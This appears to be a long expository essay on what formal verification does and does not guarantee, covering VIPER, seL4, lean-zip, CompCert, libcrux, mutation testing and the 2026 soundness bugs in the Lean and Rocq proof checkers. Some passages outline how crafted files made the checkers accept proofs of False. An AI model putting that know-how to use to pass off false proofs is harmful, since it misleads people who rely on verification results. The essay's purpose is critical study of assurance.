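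They also exclude some of the features that were supposed to make VIPER safe. The top level doesn't include resets or time-outs, so even a complete proof would have allowed a block model that reset itself wrongly, and the chip could have had the same fault. The designers told Brock and Hunt that they had not felt confident extending their method to these features, since describing a time-out requires some representation of time and of a memory that may or may not reply. Brock and Hunt's firm had a research processor, the FM8502, whose proof covered resets and memory delays of any length by representing them with an extra input.

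The remaining step was to show that the block model's results matched the top level's. Addition is one of the easier cases. The top level extends each 32-bit number to 33 bits by repeating its leading bit, adds the two, and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the result. The block model adds the original numbers and also keeps the lowest 32 bits. Repeating the leading bit increases a number by either 0 or 2³², so the two sums can differ only by a multiple of 2³², which does not affect the lowest 32 bits. Proving this in HOL required a library of theorems about bit strings, which nobody had written, and other cases were much less obvious.

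By May 1988 Cohn had a partial proof of more than seven million steps, and she stopped. MacKenzie quotes her as saying that finishing would take a great deal more work for a "dwindling research interest". *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) describes the proof as partially completed and warns against careless use of the word "verification". She gave her results to the designers, who read them and saw no obvious errors. By her account, the results for addition, subtraction and comparison were neither obviously right nor obviously wrong.

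Brock and Hunt also found that nothing in the top-level specification connects its rule for adding strings of bits with the addition of whole numbers. Someone who wrote a VIPER program to compute a + b therefore could not have proved from the specification that the answer was a + b, even when the chip reported no overflow.

### From the block model to gates and silicon

RSRE checked the next link itself, using a method called intelligent exhaustion. Two circuits without memory are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, but the number of inputs to try doubles with each extra input wire. Many of these trials are unnecessary. For example, when one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single trial with the other input marked "unknown" covers both cases. RSRE ran more than 6,000 such patterns and found errors in the early designs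 that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

A set of patterns amounts to a proof if it covers every case, but Brock and Hunt found that nobody had shown that this set did. The method also saves little work on arithmetic, because a carry can depend on every digit. Checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes roughly 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for a 4-bit adder and about 17 billion for a 32-bit one. RSRE therefore divided the ALU into eight 4-bit slices and checked those, relying on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joined them. The checks also used a version of the block model written in ELLA, a hardware design language, while Cohn worked from a version translated by hand into a logical notation, and no proof connected the two versions.

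None of the three analyses had fully covered the ALU, the component that carries out a processor's main work of arithmetic and logic. In August 1989 RSRE repeated the low-level checks on a new version of the chip, VIPER 1A, using a different tool. Kershaw reports that these checks confirmed the whole design except for some comparators, which had too many inputs for the tool to handle.

The team did not try to prove the last step, from gates to silicon. They had different manufacturers make the chip by different processes, so that a production fault in one version would probably not appear in another. They designed VIPER 1A to run in pairs that halted if their results differed. RSRE also sponsored a second, independent gate-level design in case the design software had introduced an error. These safeguards outside the proof were sensible, but two teams working from the same mistaken specification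 would both reproduce the mistake.

### Cohn's pair of models

Cohn argues that even if someone had completed every link, the result would still not prove that the chip does what its designers intended. Logic applies only to descriptions, and neither a chip nor an intention is a description, so a proof relates "a pair of models", one representing the intention and the other the device. This leaves a gap between a description and a physical machine, which Fetzer had pointed out, and another between an intention and its specification, which Smith's factoring program illustrates.

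Cohn calls the relation between these models and what they represent "uncheckable", which seems too strong. She found the interchanged names by looking at her description again, and she recommends several other checks, such as writing specifications that people can judge by reading them and asking designers to read the verifier's version of their drawings. Presumably she means that no proof can check the relation. Still, people inspecting a description can't tell when they have found the last error. Cohn was lucky to notice the interchanged names, and she acknowledges that one might prove things about a wrong description "and possibly never know it".

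She advised never using the word "verified" without naming the levels involved and the assumptions made. She said she was no expert in reliability, but guessed that this abstract kind of correctness contributed relatively little to the safety of real systems, which also depends on things like staff training and mechanical parts. At the time, a design verified only at a fairly abstract level did not seem to her significantly safer than any other. VIPER offers little evidence either way, since so few people used it.

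### The NASA review and the designers' reply

In April 1989, Brock and Hunt of Computational Logic, a company in Austin, Texas, interviewed the VIPER team and the Cambridge researchers. They accepted Cohn's first proof as complete and formal, but none of the other links. In their view, RSRE had verified VIPER in the traditional engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking, and the claim of formal verification was unfounded. Justifying that claim would require finishing Cohn's second proof, proving the whole ALU correct, adopting a more rigorous method at the gate level, and adding whole numbers to the top-level specification.

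The reviewers had a stake in the matter. They compare VIPER unfavourably with the FM8502 throughout, and MacKenzie points out that one could regard their company as a rival. The comparison is also somewhat uneven. The FM8502 had a continuous proof from its gates upwards, but nobody had yet translated its description into a commercial design language, whereas VIPER was a chip people could buy. Even so, Cohn, whose work RSRE had funded, had come to much the same conclusion about VIPER.

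The designers conceded most of Brock and Hunt's criticism. Cullyer, who had by then left RSRE, wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft. In his foreword to Brock and Hunt's published report, Kershaw accepted that the proof was incomplete in several areas concerning the meaning of computer arithmetic. He remained confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests. He added, citing Fetzer, that strictly speaking nobody can claim a "proof" of any physical device. That is true, but Brock and Hunt's criticism was about the gate-level design, which is a description, and the FM8502 suggests that a proof about such a description was feasible.

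### The dispute over the word "proof"

By then several companies had invested in VIPER, including Charter Technologies, a small English firm licensed to sell software tools for the chip. Sales were poor because VIPER was too simple and slow for many purposes, and potential customers preferred older chips whose faults they knew. In July 1990 the newspaper Computer Weekly reported that Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER in a system for railway crossings, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded the article to a mailing list for HOL users. In the article, Charter complained that it had not seen Cohn's May 1988 report until the middle of 1989, although RSRE had received a copy.

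Charter sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court in January 1991. MacKenzie writes that Charter alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter had made the claim itself in a December 1987 brochure that Cohn quotes in her paper, but the same words appeared on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE.

The Ministry contested the case vigorously. In May 1991 a minister, Kenneth Carlisle, told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER had been "proved", but that it had been verified with the best available methods and nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991). His claim about errors is accurate if "the design" means the chips, in which MacKenzie also says nobody had found a bug, but wrong if it includes the two specifications that Cohn had to correct. Carlisle also said that the Ministry was not using VIPER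 in any of its safety-critical systems.

Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard. According to MacKenzie, the court would have had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof, at least for computer systems. Cohn, Brock and Hunt all used "proof" to mean a series of valid steps in an explicit logic. Others would object that mathematicians have never proved most of mathematics in that sense, and that the standard is unreasonably strict.

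The objection has some force, and it might justify calling the argument about the ALU's slices a proof. It cannot justify the advertisements, because the comparison between the block model and the top level stopped before the arithmetic, and mathematicians don't count an unfinished argument as a proof either. Cullyer's hand proof was also of a kind mathematicians ordinarily accept, and its conclusion was false. A judge could probably have decided whether the claim was misleading without settling what a proof is.

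### What publication made possible

Cohn, Brock and Hunt found all these problems by reading documents, which they could do because the designers had been unusually open. Kershaw had required the design to be to some extent "public", because manufacturers of systems want at least two suppliers for a chip and aviation regulators want to inspect the whole design. RSRE published the upper specifications, paid for Cohn's work and gave Brock and Hunt documents and interviews. VIPER's claims attracted criticism partly because they were precise enough to test. A conventional microprocessor of the period may well have had more mistakes in its manuals, but an outsider would have had no formal specification to check them against.

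Outside reviewers could examine only the published documents, because the gate-level descriptions were commercially confidential and RSRE had not documented the simulations it ran on them. Brock and Hunt could therefore criticise the method but not look for faults in the circuit. The criticism was slow to reach people who needed it. Marconi was making prototype VIPER chips in July 1990, more than two years after Cohn's second report, and told Computer Weekly that nobody had shown it either her findings or NASA's.

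## seL4 and lean-zip: listed assumptions and tests from outside the proof

After VIPER, Cohn advised people never to call a system "verified" without naming the levels of description and the assumptions involved. The developers of seL4 have come closer than most to following that advice. seL4 is an operating-system kernel (not to be confused with the kernel of a proof checker), the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code meets its specification, and they publish a list of the proof's assumptions. They also still test it, and outsiders have tested other verified programs. Most of the faults they found were in unverified code or in specifications.

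### What the seL4 proofs establish

VIPER's designers had planned a chain of proofs from a specification down to logic gates. The seL4 developers have completed a similar chain for software on some processors. The chain starts with three security properties. A program running on seL4 cannot, without authorisation, change another program's data (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or learn information from it (confidentiality). The developers proved that the specification guarantees these properties and that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. For some processors, they also proved that the machine code behaves as the C code does, so the security properties hold for the machine code too.

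These results depend on how people set up the system. Integrity fails, for instance, if someone gives two components permission to write to each other's memory. Some versions of seL4 therefore include a verified program that sets up the system from a written description. Not every version has all the proofs, partly because they take so much work. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) reports that writing the abstract specification took four person-months and translating a prototype into C took two, while the proofs took 20 person-years, 11 for seL4 itself and 9 for proof tools and libraries.

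### The list of assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the developers have not proved:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, are correct.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state.
- Hardware: the machine works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions, and has not suffered tampering.
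- Hardware management: the kernel handles the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly, and they do not otherwise affect its behaviour.
- Virtual memory: memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs.
- Memory access by devices: no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly.
- Side channels: the model includes every route by which information could leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

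The assembly and boot code come to about 1,540 lines, compared with roughly 10,000 lines of verified code.

The developers know that the assumption about side channels is false. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long another program takes, and the model does not represent time. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. Under the assumption about devices, anyone who attaches a device that writes directly to memory has to verify its driver for the proof to apply. For virtual memory, the developers proved conditions meant to justify the assumption, but the proof checker could not determine whether they had found every condition, and they write that readers "have to trust us" on that.

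The developers separately list the assumptions that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker, Isabelle, checked this proof correctly. They think both are very unlikely to be false and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first.

### How the compiler left the list

A proof about C code normally assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. For seL4, an automatic tool now compares the compiler's output with the C code on supported processors, if the user chose the right compiler settings. So the developers no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker, which joins the compiled pieces together.

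The comparison uses four other programs: the solvers SONOLAR and Z3, and the proof checkers Isabelle and HOL4. The solvers search automatically for an answer to a logical question, and the seL4 project acknowledges that they give less assurance than the proof checkers. Ji's survey lists 819 confirmed bugs that the testing tool OpFuzz found in Z3 and another solver, CVC4.

The exchange still seems worthwhile. A compiler error that makes the machine code wrong now goes unnoticed only if the comparison also misses it. This can happen, but most solver bugs are presumably unrelated to most compiler bugs.

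Any proof about machine code also needs a description of what each instruction does. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) examined a description of about 7,000 lines that another project used in its proofs about ARM processors. Its makers had compared it extensively with real chips. ARM's manual leaves some results "unknown", meaning that the value can vary from moment to moment, but the formal description always uses the same fixed value. Someone could therefore prove that an instruction always gives the same unknown result, even though on a real processor it might not. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this affects the proofs that used the description. They found the discrepancy by reading the definitions closely, much as Cohn found her interchanged names.

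### What a short list is worth

seL4's developers argue that their assumptions are not a weakness, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific items instead of the many thousands of lines of code they would have to examine in an unverified kernel. Gerwin Klein, one of the project's leaders, said in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and leaves attackers and reviewers with the remaining parts.

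This is persuasive for the assembly and boot code, which a person can read in a few days. It is less persuasive for the hardware, where a short entry covers an enormous amount. Murray and van Oorschot discuss two attacks on hardware. In Rowhammer, a program changes memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones, although proofs about software generally assume that a cell changes only when something writes to it. Spectre, made public in January 2018, exploits the way processors run instructions in advance on a guess and leave traces in the cache. Both attacks fall under items on seL4's list, so the list was in a sense complete, but nobody could have learned of either attack by reading "the hardware works correctly".

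People can also overlook the list of assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot compare it to the fine print in an insurance policy. In February 2018, a Google search returned more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explained why the proofs didn't guarantee this. Even experts need time to work out what the theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand it well enough to give two lectures.

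seL4's developers think that they or others could eventually prove the assembly and boot code correct, but that "there will always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world". People have to check those assumptions by means other than proof.

### What the developers still test

The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some cover parts that the proofs assume are correct, such as cache handling, and some cover unverified versions of seL4. Others check that existing libraries still work with the kernel.

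They also test verified code to find out whether the specification describes what the developers intended, which makes this testing a form of validation. The tests are unlikely to catch the code departing from its specification, since the proof rules that out if its assumptions hold.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is fairly strong evidence that the list of assumptions identifies the right places to look for defects. However, a functional correctness defect is a difference between the code and the specification, so code that matched the specification but did something users did not want would not count.

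### Fuzzing lean-zip

In 2026, AI agents produced lean-zip, a verified version of zlib, a widely used data compression library. It is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted zlib from C, passed zlib's test suite and proved the new code correct.

One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte (1,024³ bytes), and at every compression level,

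decompress(compress(data)) = data

This guarantee is useful, because a compression program that loses data is worse than none, but it is a weak specification on its own. Two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything, much as 1 and 14 satisfied Smith's specification for factoring. The theorem also covers only decompressing files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would supply a file made some other way. Other theorems cover parts of the compression format, and the test suite gives some evidence that lean-zip does the same job as the original.

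*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post by kirancodes, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the work, a version of Anthropic's Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for data. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

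After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code but two faults outside it. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the header of a ZIP file and which nobody had proved anything about. The header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes would therefore crash the program.

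The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. Computers normally do this arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴, so if a file claimed a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result was

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

Lean's runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read an almost unlimited amount of data into them. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and Lean's (2026) release notes record a fix on 14 April. The runtime is part of the trusted base of any verified Lean program that people run, but it is separate from Lean's kernel, where a fault could cast doubt on the theorem itself.

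Neither fault contradicts the theorem, and the blogger regards the absence of errors in the verified code as the more remarkable result. It is hard to say how much the proofs contributed to that absence. The tools detected crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem is about getting the original data back. Lean's design prevents many memory errors even in unverified programs, and the fault in the unverified parser was a missing size check that did not corrupt memory in the parser's own code. Fuzzing an unverified Lean program of similar size would have helped to separate the effect of the proofs from that of Lean's design, but the post reports no such comparison.

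The post also shows how easy it is to lose track of what a proof covers. It describes everything left after the theorems were removed as "purely the verified code", but later explains that some of it, the code for ZIP archives, never had any theorems.

### Csmith and the verified compiler

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each generated program has only one correct result, so the researchers compiled it with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

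One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved that much of the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Csmith found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads and interprets the C program. For example, CompCert mishandled a test of whether −1 is less than a value that is always 0 or 1, and returned "false". Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

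Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The description placed no limit on the field, on the assumption that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject them, so the environment assumption held in this case, but the proof was about an instruction that no PowerPC processor has.

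Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, in about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs there, and they had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs of that kind. This makes their result better evidence for the value of proof than lean-zip's clean record. But the programs Csmith generated at that time contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the experiment didn't test how CompCert handled them.

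CompCert's developers continued to find testing useful. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who appears to be one of them writes that Csmith helped to validate the formal description of C and found cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. A compiler that stops produces no wrong code, so such failures can be consistent with a proof that its output is correct.

### A wrong constant in libcrux

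The faults in CompCert and lean-zip were in unverified code. In 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software reported a case where the code was correct but the specification was wrong. The case involved the implementation of ML-KEM in libcrux, a cryptographic library made by Cryspen. ML-KEM is an American standard for agreeing on secret keys, and it is meant to withstand quantum computers.

ML-KEM compresses numbers by scaling and rounding them, and later decompresses them. To round the result of dividing by N, a program can add N/2 before dividing and then discard the remainder. Compression divides by 3,329, so the constant to add is 1,664. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits kept, so the constant should be 2ᵈ⁻¹. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* points out that the specification used 1,664 for both. With d = 4, decompressing 0 should give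 0, but the specification gives 1,664/16 = 104.

The code used the right constant, so a proof that it met this specification should have failed. It did not fail, because the build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant module without checking it. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as verified. Symbolic Software also found a false lemma, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit, in a module that the checker skipped by default because checking it was slow. The trusted base therefore includes the build settings.

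Symbolic Software was in open dispute with Cryspen by then. A week earlier, its *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) had accused Cryspen of overstating what its proofs achieved and of keeping quiet about a bug that made the library give different results on different machines. Symbolic Software says Cryspen responded by blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes. The calculation is easy to check, however, and the constant is wrong. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the consequences, writing that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for each of five values of d. For d = 11, the two disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both turn 0 into 0.

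Cryspen responded to the earlier findings before the wrong constant was reported. Its chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026), wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company's guarantees cover only the modules it has verified, that unverified parts need review and testing, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He took responsibility for the bug that affected some machines, which was in an unverified fallback that his test computers never used. He also said that the company was making its documentation more precise.

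The wrong constant doesn't strictly contradict Bhargavan's statement, because it was in a specification and not in code. But it suggests that "verified" was again being used for more than anyone had checked, as it was with VIPER. Bhargavan was open about similar mistakes in an earlier library, HACL*, where he and his colleagues twice found that the specification was wrong and had to change both the code and the proofs. *Verification Theatre* (2026), a paper by Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine of them in unverified code.

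### Changing the program to test the specification

Someone who suspects that a specification is too weak can deliberately break the program and see whether the proof still succeeds. Researchers call this mutation testing and each altered program a mutant. If a mutant behaves wrongly and the proof still succeeds, the specification does not exclude that behaviour.

Ji illustrates this with a function that adds one to every number in a list. The specification requires each number in the result to be one more than the corresponding number in the original. The proof still succeeds for a mutant that also deletes the last number, because every remaining number is correct and the specification doesn't require the two lists to have the same length.

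A surviving mutant does not always indicate a mistake. Specifications deliberately leave some choices open, such as how to sort, and some changes don't affect what a program does. Ji's tool, FAST, therefore also runs each mutant on the program's ordinary tests. The shortened list fails a test that expects [0, 1, 2] to become [1, 2, 3]. When a mutant passes the proof but fails a test, the specification probably omits something the testers wanted.

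Ji first applied the tool to Diem, a payment system that began at Meta. It found 404 places to alter the code and reported 16 surviving mutants. Thirteen revealed omissions, which the developers fixed. One of these mutants added 0 instead of 1 to an account's transaction count. The proof still succeeded, although without that count an attacker might be able to submit the same payment twice. Of the other three mutants, one behaved identically to the original and two differed from it in ways the specification was meant to allow.

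In s2n, Amazon's software for encrypted connections, 348 mutants survived 72 hours of testing. Ji examined 22 of them and confirmed 21 omissions. One mutant survived the tests even though it would have crashed whenever it reached the altered line.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) tried the method on a larger scale, using 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier. They generated 118,458 mutants, of which 30,459 survived. One person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files. Of these 284, 157 behaved like the original program, 50 were unclear, and 77 pointed to weaknesses in five specifications. One of these specifications, for a program that finds the elements common to two lists, required every element in the result to be in both lists but did not require every common element to be in the result. A program that always returned an empty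 list would have satisfied it.

The method works best when software can redo the proof automatically, because each mutant needs a new proof attempt. FAST therefore can't handle proofs that people write step by step in Isabelle, which include most of seL4's. Mutation can also show that a specification doesn't constrain something the program does, but not that the program and the specification both omit something. For example, the Thule software had no rule about the moon, so mutation would have had nothing to alter.

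A specification can also demand too much or contradict itself. *Vero* (2026), a collection of verified software for testing AI agents, had agents look for such errors by trying to prove that the reference program violated a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that it conflicted with another specification. The researchers checked each proof by hand and confirmed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 released projects. This approach could in principle have caught the wrong constant in libcrux, because the code there disagreed with the specification.

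Finding an omission is useful only if people strengthen the specification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that when a proof fails shortly before a release, an organisation may instead weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. The change can look like ordinary engineering judgement to colleagues, so the article recommends reviewing specification changes as carefully as code changes.

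### What a test can show about a proof

No test can refute a valid proof. Murray and van Oorschot point out that a successful Rowhammer attack on a verified system would leave the theorem about the model true. The attack would be a defeater for the belief that the real system is safe, because it would show that the memory does not behave as modeled. A single failed test is enough for this, but it doesn't identify the cause. Fuzzing lean-zip exposed two faults, and the same 156-byte file could trigger either one, depending on its declared size. Someone had to trace one fault to the parser and the other to the runtime.

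Successful tests provide weaker evidence. There are more than 10³⁷⁵ different files of 156 bytes, and 105 million runs cover almost none of them. Fuzzers do much better than that fraction suggests, because they favour inputs that make the program do something new. But Murray and van Oorschot note that relying on fuzzing alone means assuming that the program will never reach a state in use that it did not reach during testing, and that this assumption is very unlikely to hold for any program of realistic size. Statistics also limits how much confidence testing without failures can justify.

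Tests also depend on assumptions. Csmith relies on the compilers not all making the same mistake, and FAST relies on test writers thinking of something the specification writers forgot. Using separate people or programs helps, but their errors may overlap. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built two checkers for each file format, and independent reviewers found errors in specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. Comparing the checkers exposed some errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but according to the paper, the two checkers' errors were not independent.

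People deciding whether they have tested enough need to estimate how many defects remain. Of the 38 defects reported in *Vero*, one AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 33 and another, Codex, found 30, with 25 in common. Opus thus found five-sixths of the defects that Codex found. If it also found five-sixths of all the defects, a rough calculation from the published counts gives a total of about 40, of which the two models together missed about two. But if defects that are hard for one model to find are also hard for the other, the total is higher, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the overlap.

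## The Lean proof checker: who checks the checker

seL4's developers advise anyone worried about their proof to worry about the proof checker last. They use Isabelle, but users of other checkers tend to take the same view. In 2026 several people looked hard for ways to make two of those checkers, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so anyone who gets one such proof past a checker can get a proof of anything past it. They succeeded with both.

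### Why kernels are small

A proof assistant is a large program, and its automatic search procedures (called tactics), special notation and editor can all contain mistakes. Designers therefore leave the final check of a proof to the kernel, which applies only the basic rules of the logic. John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, argues in the slides *HOL Light* that a prover becomes far more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of code, and describes two ways to arrange this.

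In the LCF approach, named after a program written at Edinburgh in the 1970s, only the kernel can create theorems. Paulson's history, *50 years of proof assistants*, explains that the programming language enforces this with a special type for theorems, whose values only the kernel can produce. For example, one kernel function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If it receives anything else, it reports an error. A tactic can call such functions in any order, so a badly written tactic may fail or prove something useless, but it cannot prove something false. The program can also discard each proof once it has the theorem, which helped when memory was scarce. HOL, which Cohn used for VIPER, works this way, and so does Isabelle.

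The de Bruijn approach stores the whole proof so that a separate program can check it. Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. A proof of "if A and B, then A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns the first. The kernel checks a proof by working out the expression's type and comparing it with the statement. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel does nothing else, so bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness.

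Because Lean stores its proofs, anyone who distrusts its kernel can write another and run it on the same file. Isabelle's users have no equivalent. In a mailing-list exchange with Paulson, Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's developers, wishes for a HOL checker that other people would write and maintain in a different programming language. But a kernel that checks stored proofs tends to be bigger. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long, whereas Lean's has to run programs that occur inside proofs and process inductive types, which are definitions that build objects step by step. For example, the natural numbers can be defined by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1. Several of the faults found in 2026 were in the code for inductive types.

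### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026, a search with an AI model found seven proofs of False in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but some in unofficial Lean checkers. This was not a fair comparison, because the model had better hints about where to look in Rocq.

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the fault required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

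Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have worked on the problem for nearly a century. Lean accepted Kumar's file, which had no gaps marked in it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in Rust.

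The disproof was wrong. Lean's developers explained why in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug affected inductive types that use another type as a container, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel first rewrites such a definition in a simpler form and then checks that form. Some containers take a parameter that their contents never mention. The rewriting dropped that parameter, so the kernel never checked it, and someone could put a meaningless expression there and use the resulting type to prove False.

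The expression in Kumar's file took a component out of an object as though the object were of a different kind, like taking the numerator of a date. Lean's front end, which translates what users type into the kernel's language, would have rejected it, but the file sent the definition straight to the kernel.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, apparently the blogger who had tried to break lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a corrected version the same day.

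nanoda did check the parameter that Lean skipped, but it had an unrelated fault. When an expression took a component out of an object, nanoda did not verify the name of the object's type, so it accepted the very expression that Lean had never examined. Jeremy Chen had already reported this fault. nanoda's current version no longer had it, and the Collatz file passed only a version that was a week out of date.

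Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both faults were found together because models strong enough to find them had just become available. Kumar also stood to gain. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that Kumar used the fault to help launch a company built on Candle, a checker that Kumar and others have proved correct. The fault was still real. Paulson, another developer of a rival system, declined to gloat in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

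### More ways to prove False

Further fixes followed on 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) notes which of the faults could affect users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator builds a proof inside a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, then exports it to a plain file for one or more kernels to check. This stops attacks that rely on running code next to the kernel, but two of the faults remained in the exported file, and users needed an additional kernel to catch them.

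Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which the company's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes all three. A separate checker protected against some better than others.

- **Stored equalities.** Lean's test for whether two expressions are equal never wrongly answers yes, but it sometimes misses an equality. The kernel stored its results in groups. Once it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it treated a and c as equal, even if the test alone would have answered no. The answer therefore depended on which questions had come earlier. A crafted file could make the kernel give one answer while working out a definition's type and another while working out how to compute with it, and the mismatch led to False. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this, and nanoda rejected both.
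- **Memory.** Lean's runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a file could make the count overflow, and the kernel then went on using memory that the runtime had released. Checkers that did not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.
- **Data inside proofs.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise one could take two proofs of a statement, one containing 0 and the other 1, and conclude that 0 = 1. To apply this ban, the kernel has to recognise statements, which it did by simplifying an expression's type. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel carried on as though it were not dealing with a statement, when it should have rejected the file. nanoda accepted the same false proof, presumably because it made the same mistake.

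A fourth problem was in GMP, the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), older versions of GMP could lead Lean to wrong results in rare cases. The developers now require a newer version and, by default, limit each number in the kernel to 128 MB. The limit is partly meant to keep the kernel's arithmetic within the range where GMP has been used heavily, so even the kernel relies here on operating experience.

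A false proof can also look valid without any fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's usual blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security firm traced the problem to the function Lean uses to extract part of a string. Whether the fault is in the kernel matters to the people who repair Lean, but a user looking at the check marks would have been misled either way.

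### Many kernels and one test set

After the Collatz case, Lean's developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. The public website Lean Kernel Arena compares these checkers by running them on valid proofs, which they should accept, and invalid ones, which they should reject. By late November 2026 it had 36 entries, written in languages including Haskell, COBOL and Fortran. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs then on the site.

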